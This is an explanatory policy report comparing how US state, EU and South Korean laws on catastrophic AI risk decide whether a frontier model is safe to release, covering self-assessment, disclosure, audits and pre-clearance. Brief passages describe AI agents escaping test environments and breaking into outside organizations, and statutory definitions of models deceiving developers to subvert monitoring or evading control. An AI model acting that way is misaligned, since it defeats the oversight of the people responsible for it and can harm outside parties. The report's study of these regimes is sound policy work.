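# Developers' Own Evaluations or Government Approval: How Binding Rules on Catastrophic AI Risk Decide Whether a Model Is Safe

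## What do self-assessment, disclosure and government pre-clearance mean?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models, and since 2024 several legislatures have passed laws on the catastrophic risks of those models. The American state statutes define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing roughly 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Any such law has to establish who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under self-assessment, the developer tests its own model and makes that decision itself. Disclosure adds a legal duty to publish safety information or file it with an authority. Under pre-clearance, also called licensing or approval regulation, the developer cannot release the model until a government body has approved it.

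### The models and the tests

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A foundation model is trained on very broad data, usually by predicting the next piece of text, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, define frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because safety work has to start before anyone knows what a new model can do, so the definition includes models that turn out to be harmless. They concede that it is too loose for a statute, and legislators have mostly used computing power as a stand-in. The American state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union puts its heaviest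 duties on models above 10²⁵.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much harm a model could do, or help a person do, if someone deliberately misused it. Testers might check whether it can guide a non-expert through the hard steps of making a biological weapon, or how far it can get into a computer network. Such results have already changed company decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restricted its Mythos model to a small set of vetted organizations. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

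A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections hold when testers try to get around them. These protections include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting who can use its riskier functions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes the two kinds of test when it describes outside assessments as a way to confirm company claims about "critical safety capabilities and mitigations".

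Neither test determines by itself whether a model should be released. A model that could help with a weapon may be tolerable with strong safeguards but not without them, so someone has to decide how much remaining risk is too much. They may decide to release the model without restrictions, release it with extra safeguards, or not release it at all. The measurements are also unsettled. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the developers Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

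### Six decisions in any safety regime

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues analyze disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as separate tools, but find that these categories are malleable. A government can grant a license based on tests that the applicant ran, and a disclosure law can also require an audit. It helps to first ask who makes each of six decisions.

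1. Who sets the standard? Someone has to name the harms that count and the level of risk that is acceptable. A statute can do the naming and leave the level to the developer.
2. Who runs the tests? It may be the developer, a contractor the developer picks, an accredited outside body or a government laboratory.
3. Who checks them? A regulator who reads a published summary is checking very little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the word "auditing" for outsiders who assess a company's systems and practices against standards and verify its safety claims, with deep access to non-public information.
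4. Who decides on release?
5. Who sees the results? Published documents are often redacted, so the public may see less than an authority does.
6. When can the state stop a model? The answer may be never, or after a breach of the law, or whenever an authority finds the model too dangerous, or at any time until the authority says yes.

The table places six arrangements on this grid in their simplest form.

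| Arrangement | Sets the standard | Runs the tests | Checks them | Decides on release | Sees the results | State can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-regulation | Developer | Developer | No one, unless invited | Developer | Whomever the developer chooses | Only under general law |
| Self-assessment with disclosure | Developer, on topics the law lists | Developer or its contractor | Authority and public, mostly on paper | Developer | Public, often in redacted form; authority | No; penalties for breaking the duties |
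| Third-party audit | Developer, law or both | Developer | Outside auditor | Developer | Auditor, then authority or public | No |
| Pre-release access | Developer; government for its own tests | Developer and government | Government testers | Developer | Government, before the public | Only if a power to block goes with it |
| Power to block | Law or authority | Developer, outside body or government | Authority | Developer, unless the state objects | Authority | Yes, by order |
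| Pre-clearance | Law or authority | Developer, outside body or government | Authority | Authority | Authority | Yes, by withholding approval |

Real regimes combine several rows of the table. Audits and pre-release access in particular are added to some other arrangement. Illinois, for instance, has added a compulsory audit to its disclosure rules. An auditor may make the developer's decision much better informed, but the developer still decides, as the fourth column shows. The decision passes to someone else only in the last two rows.

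Those two rows differ in what happens when the government does nothing. If the agency is idle or overworked, the developer can release the model under a power to block but must wait under pre-clearance. Pre-clearance therefore puts the burdens of proof and delay on the developer, while a power to block leaves the government to find the danger in time. Anderljung and colleagues draw a related distinction between supervision, which penalizes non-compliance after the fact, and licensing, which tries to prevent it.

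Who runs the tests is also a separate question, as two bills before the US Congress show. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the MONITOR Act would require approval before release but would rely on independent verification organizations for the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and give the Commerce Secretary a power to block. The MONITOR Act would therefore set the stricter requirement for release, but the government would do less of the testing.

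Licensing can also begin before release. Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring a license to develop a frontier model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before releasing them. A regime that governs only public release does not cover this internal use.

### Binding and voluntary rules

A rule is binding if breaking it carries a legal penalty. Much of what governs frontier AI is not binding. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, 20 companies pledged to withhold models that posed unacceptable risks. Anthropic's handling of Mythos was consistent with the pledge, but CSIS points out that no authority could have required it, and another company might have released the model.

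The federal government's position in 2026 is harder to classify. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. Ten days later, the government issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes what must be the same episode, in which the government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. In practice, then, the government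 had the power to block models under trade law, without an AI safety statute.

In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system, though the administration had not published the text. The framework in the June order is voluntary under the legal test, but without the text, outsiders could hardly tell whether a developer could refuse without consequences.

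### From licensing proposals to disclosure laws

In 2023 licensing was a mainstream idea. OpenAI advocated it for powerful models, and Anderljung and colleagues cite an April 2023 survey in which 70 percent of Americans supported government pre-approval of certain AI systems. The first big legislative attempt, California's S.B. 1047, stopped short of licensing but would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have put duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy industry opposition and commissioned an expert report, which appeared in June 2025 and stressed transparency. In September 2025 he signed a much lighter disclosure law, S.B. 53. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act that December, and Illinois followed in 2026. Licensing has since come back, but so far only in proposals.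 Besides MONITOR, there is the Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that it would require companies to get a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI at all.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue about these laws often slide between a description, a judgment and a forecast.

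The descriptive claim, that binding rules now mostly require self-assessment with disclosure, can be tested by reading the statutes. CSIS compared nine frameworks and found a shared core: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Only three of the nine are enacted state laws. The others are a vetoed bill, two pending bills, a voluntary European code that fills in the duties of a binding act, the Seoul pledges, and a proposal by Anthropic. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to hold back high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select. That is a little too strong, since the federal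 Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from five large developers before release, though the companies still decide whether to release them.

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a dozen co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that disclosure is the right design for now because policymakers face a dilemma about evidence. If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they leave the public exposed. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma, because companies hold much of the expertise and their reports give later legislators something to go on. Guha and colleagues also worry about the practicality of the alternatives, since no American agency was well placed or funded to audit AI systems when they wrote. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by a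 former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, instead treats voluntary commitments as a start and calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight. Counting statutes cannot settle this dispute, because legislatures sometimes pass what industry will tolerate. CSIS thinks this explains a good deal of what dropped out of the state bills.

Anderljung and colleagues predicted in 2023 that government intervention would eventually be needed. They used "intervention" to cover increasingly strict measures, from mandatory disclosure, through fines by a supervisory authority, to licensing. In that broad sense, the disclosure laws have already confirmed the prediction. The dispute is over the narrower prediction that governments will have to take some release decisions away from developers, either through a power to block releases or through pre-clearance.

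Even the narrow forecast is compatible with the description, since the description concerns the law as it stands and the forecast concerns what the law will have to become. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a progression from one to the other. Companies first share the results of their own tests, independent bodies gradually take on testing, and regulators may "in time" decide whether to authorize high-risk models. Ziosi similarly defends S.B. 53 but insists that regulation should not stop there.

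The judgment behind disclosure is the one that can become outdated, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it has. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he argues that transparency was the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that Mythos ended that period. He now wants compulsory third-party testing for four risks (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the others) and a government power to block models that fail. Amodei has a stake in the outcome, because his company helped pass the disclosure laws and would be subject to their replacement. Guha and colleagues warn that some kinds of AI regulation could entrench powerful incumbents.

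Anderljung and colleagues make licensing conditional on both evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and signs that other regulatory approaches are inadequate. Amodei's argument for a power to block relies mostly on evidence of harm. Someone who accepts everything he writes about Mythos could still reply that there has been little time to show whether disclosure is inadequate, since Newsom signed S.B. 53 only in September 2025.

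## Who decides that a model is safe enough under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

Under all three state laws, the developer decides whether its model is safe enough. California's S.B. 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and two of the Illinois duties start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as one regulatory template, and much of their wording is identical. CSIS counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines for reporting accidents, their maximum fines, and Illinois's requirement that an outsider check the developer's compliance.

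### The harms and the companies that the laws cover

All three statutes define catastrophic risk in the same words, as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. California's enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires both this level of harm and one of these causes. Some summaries, including Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, list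 them as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The definition specifies the kind and size of the harm, but none of the statutes sets a probability of such an incident, such as one in a hundred or one in a million, above which the developer must hold the model back. Any limit of that kind is left to the developer.

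Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward that total along with the original training. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report at release, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil-penalty clauses in all three statutes name only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train a model above the threshold, skip the report and face no civil penalty under those clauses.

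Business groups raised a version of this problem before S.B. 53 passed. They pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small firms can build powerful and potentially risky models, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The governor's expert group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size.

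### What the developer writes and who reads it

The main document is the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish, follow and review at least once a year. It has to cover ten topics:

- how the company draws on national, international and industry standards;
- the capability thresholds it uses, meaning the levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
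- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them;
- how it reviews its tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- when it updates the framework;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
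- its internal governance;
- how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The statutes list the topics a company must address but let the company decide how to address them. According to the committee analysis, S.B. 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's version is slightly more demanding, because the company must describe its approach "in detail". The fourth topic is the closest any of the texts comes to regulating the decision to release a model, and it leaves that decision to the company.

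Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. It may report that no outside evaluators took part. The report may appear on the same day as the model, so no official needs to see it in advance. A limited release to a few customers counts as deployment and requires a report, but internal use does not.

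For models used internally, large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. Earlier drafts of S.B. 53 would have made these assessments public.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents. Most kinds of incident count only if they involve actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that does the same, or harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. A theft of weights that hurt nobody would not be reportable on its own. Deception is reportable even without harm if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

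California and Illinois also protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. An employee who sues in California must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. Legislators removed contractors from California's S.B. 53, so its whistleblower protections do not cover the outside specialists whom companies hire to attack a model's safeguards. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the new act in good faith.

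| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
| Receives the filings | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Framework | Ten topics | Same ten, "in detail" | Same ten |
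| Transparency report | By the time of release | By the time of release | By the time of release, with machine-readable summaries |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
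| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Who sues for breaches | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Express power to stop an unsafe release | None | None | None |

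Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028. The rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers and registration, and the ban on false statements, take effect with the act on January 1, 2027. Law firms describe these dates differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says "many substantive compliance obligations" start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is closer to the text in referring to "certain obligations", including the audit.

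During 2027, an Illinois transparency report must summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This should matter little for companies that already have a framework because California requires one. It is less clear whether Illinois could penalize a company in 2027 for departing from that framework. The penalty clause covers any failure by a large developer to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and the definition of a framework does not depend on the 2028 requirement.

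### One model from training to release

Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue operates in all three states and trains a new model in 2028, when every duty in the three laws applies. Its published framework promises that if a model can guide a non-expert through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will release it only with a filter that stops at least 99 percent of requests for such help. The company chose both the capability threshold and the percentage.

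New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement most resembles a license, but the statutes list only names, addresses, major owners and contact people as contents of the statement. The agencies can ask for more information, but neither statute authorizes them to refuse a statement because the model is dangerous. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which the agency can impose itself after a hearing.

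During training, the company itself determines when the model passes 10²⁶ operations, and it does not have to notify anyone at that point. It then chooses the tests and the testers. If the testers find that the model can help a non-expert get most of the way to making a pathogen, the company decides whether that crosses its threshold.

Meanwhile the company's engineers want to use the model to write code for the next one. The company decides whether that is safe enough, and its next quarterly filing summarizes any assessment it made of the risk. None of the three state laws authorizes anyone to order the company to stop, even if the summary alarms an official who reads it. New York's office can pass the summary to other government bodies, and a federal agency might have powers of its own.

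By the planned release date, the company has concluded that the model crosses the threshold, and its filter stops only 97 percent of the test requests. The company could delay the release and improve the filter, or release the model anyway and break its own framework. It could also change the framework to require 95 percent, release the model, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of the change. The statutes don't forbid a company from lowering its own standard, and they don't require an official to approve the justification.

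The state's main chance to act comes after this. The attorneys general can compare the transparency report with the framework and sue if they find a breach. If someone gets hurt, the deadlines for reporting the incident start to run. State offices must review developers' incident reports and may forward them to other parts of government. The public will get only anonymized totals, starting with a California report due from January 2027.

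### What the state can punish

The attorneys general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish or file a compliant document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or that makes a prohibited false statement. In Illinois, the attorney general can also seek penalties from a developer that fails to have the audit done.

The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change from the voluntary pledges companies made in Seoul. A company that promises a 99 percent filter but releases the model with a 97 percent one has broken the law, even if nobody is harmed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three statutes, credits mandated transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments. This is true only as far as the commitments are specific. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to enforce in court than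 a percentage, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. New York's requirement of detail slightly offsets that incentive.

The ban on false statements may let courts look more closely at a developer's safety evaluations. It covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company announced that its model posed no serious biological risk after running a few careless tests, a court deciding whether the statement was reasonable would have to examine those tests. But the court would be judging only the statement, and the company could correct it and leave the model on the market.

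The penalties are small for companies of this size. In the example, releasing the model in breach of the framework could cost the company up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in all, about 0.1 percent of its revenue. A court might find more than one violation, and a lawsuit has other costs. Still, an earlier version of S.B. 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million.

Someone also has to notice the breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism seems fair, and it also applies to New York, whose act has no whistleblower rules. Neither statute sets up routine inspections or state testing of models. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,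 public safety or national security, but they must keep the redacted information for five years, so the evidence should still exist if an investigator finds a reason to ask for it.

### Whether the state can stop a release

None of the three statutes expressly lets an official or a court delay or stop a release because the model is too dangerous. The remedy for breaking the safety and disclosure duties is a civil penalty. S.B. 53 mentions injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only in its whistleblower chapter, which lets an employee ask a court to halt retaliation.

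All three acts leave other laws in place, so an attorney general might still find grounds for an injunction in those laws. In New York and Illinois, a court might conceivably order an unregistered company to stop operating its model, because the registration clause forbids operating one without registering. The company could end the matter by filing the required statement and paying what it owed, no matter how dangerous the model was.

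New York's office also has the power to make rules, which the offices in California and Illinois mostly lack. The office may consider new reporting and publication requirements, such as requiring companies to send it their frameworks directly. That could make disclosure in New York much more thorough over time, but the power probably does not extend to approving models.

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through certain criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.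 The Attorney General could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

Even under that bill, the company would have made the first decision, and nobody would have had to approve the model. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction to block the model, and the court, rather than a regulator, would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 had a similar ban, also backed by injunctions.

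The amending bill, S. 8828, published by the New York State Senate (2026), replaced the whole article. The new version drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the provision for injunctions and the duty to keep repeatable test records, but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it into line with California's law.

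Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the ban may have been in force for about a week in March before the amendment removed it. Comparisons written in 2025, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, still list the ban as a feature of the New York law.

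### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an independent annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to a company from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. California's S.B. 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in the bill's final weeks.

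The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act does not require the state to accredit auditors, and a company can keep the same auditor year after year. An auditor who wants next year's contract therefore still has some reason to favor the company, although the report must disclose conflicts of interest and the lead auditor must sign it.

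As written, the act gives the auditor fairly generous access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act does not mention access to the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to rerun a test would have to argue that the model counts as necessary material.

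The auditor then reports on whether the company "substantially complied" with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the required audit does not cover them. The report must also describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, explain the audit's methods and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

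Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the company may still redact it. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to get one sometimes, though the act does not specify how. An unfavorable report has no automatic consequence, but it would give the Attorney General a much better starting point for a lawsuit than a newspaper story would.

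Illinois lets a developer comply with a designated federal law in place of the state act, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's. A developer therefore can't use this option to avoid a strict audit. The equivalent clauses in California and New York concern only incident reporting.

All this should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, which is the weakness that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified in California. It does much less to establish whether the framework is any good, because the auditor checks compliance with the act, and the act largely holds the company to a framework it wrote itself. An audit as *Frontier AI Auditing* describes it would also verify the company's safety claims. The Illinois auditor may do some of this, because checking for misleading statements about catastrophic risk could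 mean looking at the evidence behind them. A framework with precise promises would also give the auditor more to test.

In the pathogen filter example, the auditor could confirm that the company ran the tests it had promised, that the filter stopped 97 percent of the requests, and that the right executives approved the release. If the company had kept its 99 percent rule, the auditor would have to report a material deviation. If it had lowered the rule to 95 percent before the release and published its reasons on time, the auditor could properly find that it had complied, even though the act makes no one responsible for deciding whether 95 percent is enough.

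## Do the European Union, South Korea and China follow the same pattern?

The European Union and South Korea also leave testing and the release decision to the developer. However, an EU regulator can have a model restricted or withdrawn after release, a power the American state laws don't provide. China makes companies wait for official acceptance before they launch a public generative AI service, but its officials mostly check for forbidden content.

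### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission's AI Office can designate smaller models too. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the American threshold (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025) and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used to train their newer models.

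Article 55 of the act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers can do the evaluation themselves, and the act does not specify a result that the model has to achieve.

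The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a 2025 document that companies can sign to show how they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter names risks that signatories must consider. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes these as ranging from major accidents to loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories commit not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, but each company defines what level of risk is acceptable.

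The code binds only its signatories. Other developers must still show that they comply with the act (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*), but they can do so in another way. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, and Schwab and colleagues found no harmonized technical standard that could take the code's place. Europe's most detailed rules on catastrophic risk are therefore optional, and a company that declines them faces only the four broadly worded duties.

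The code has stricter rules on outside evaluators than California or New York. Signatories must use them unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find adequate experts. The developer first judges whether either exception applies. CSIS reports that companies complained that even this went beyond the act. But Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

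### What goes to the AI Office, and when

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The American state laws don't require this. A signatory of the code also gives the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a report on that model's risks, tests and safeguards. The report must describe how the company uses the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The act itself is less clear about internal use, and Delaney and colleagues say only that it arguably covers it.

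The act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. CSIS lists the deadlines that the code adds for signatories. A signatory has two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment.

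Most of these deadlines are longer than New York's 72 hours, but they cover more kinds of incidents. In Europe, a theft of model weights could count as a serious breach even if nobody got hurt.

If the company with the 97 percent pathogen filter had signed the code and sold its model in Europe, it would send the AI Office its reasoning at about the time of release and would not have to wait for a reply. The company would still be assessing its own model, but the regulator would have that assessment and could act on it later.

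Much of what the company files is never published. The code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive details. The act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in what it receives. Some of the secrecy has a safety purpose. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their defenses against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because a published description could help those employees get around them.

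The AI Office therefore probably sees more than any American state agency, but the European public has a weaker right to information. In practice, though, Europeans can read whatever the same companies publish under California's law.

### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The duties on model developers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), call for corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with $3 billion in annual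 revenue could therefore be fined $90 million, compared with $3 million for a first violation in all three American states together.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where it considers this "necessary and appropriate". It can fine a developer that refuses. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the new powers include evaluation before release, whereas Schwab and colleagues call them post-market supervision. Either way, no developer has to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

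The Digital Omnibus has not postponed any of this. It delayed the act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and policing, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

So far the Commission has used only the mildest of the four powers, the request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Dozens of companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). On September 11 a Commission spokesman told journalists that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had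 not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Those incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. During tests in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into outside organizations. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent both companies requests for information. It sent them after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports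 that formal investigations could open in December or January.

The case may also show what the act doesn't cover. The act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts doubt that it applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the legal experts are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from sale but might have no authority over an accident in the laboratory that built it.

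Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can hire help, and it has a contract with the testing organization METR for methods of assessing loss-of-control risk, but its power to block a model is of little use if it lacks the people to find the problem.

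### South Korea's safety duties

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety article, Article 32, covers AI systems above a computing threshold. The 2026 enforcement decree sets that threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adds further criteria. The company responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The article does not require the company to wait for the ministry's approval.

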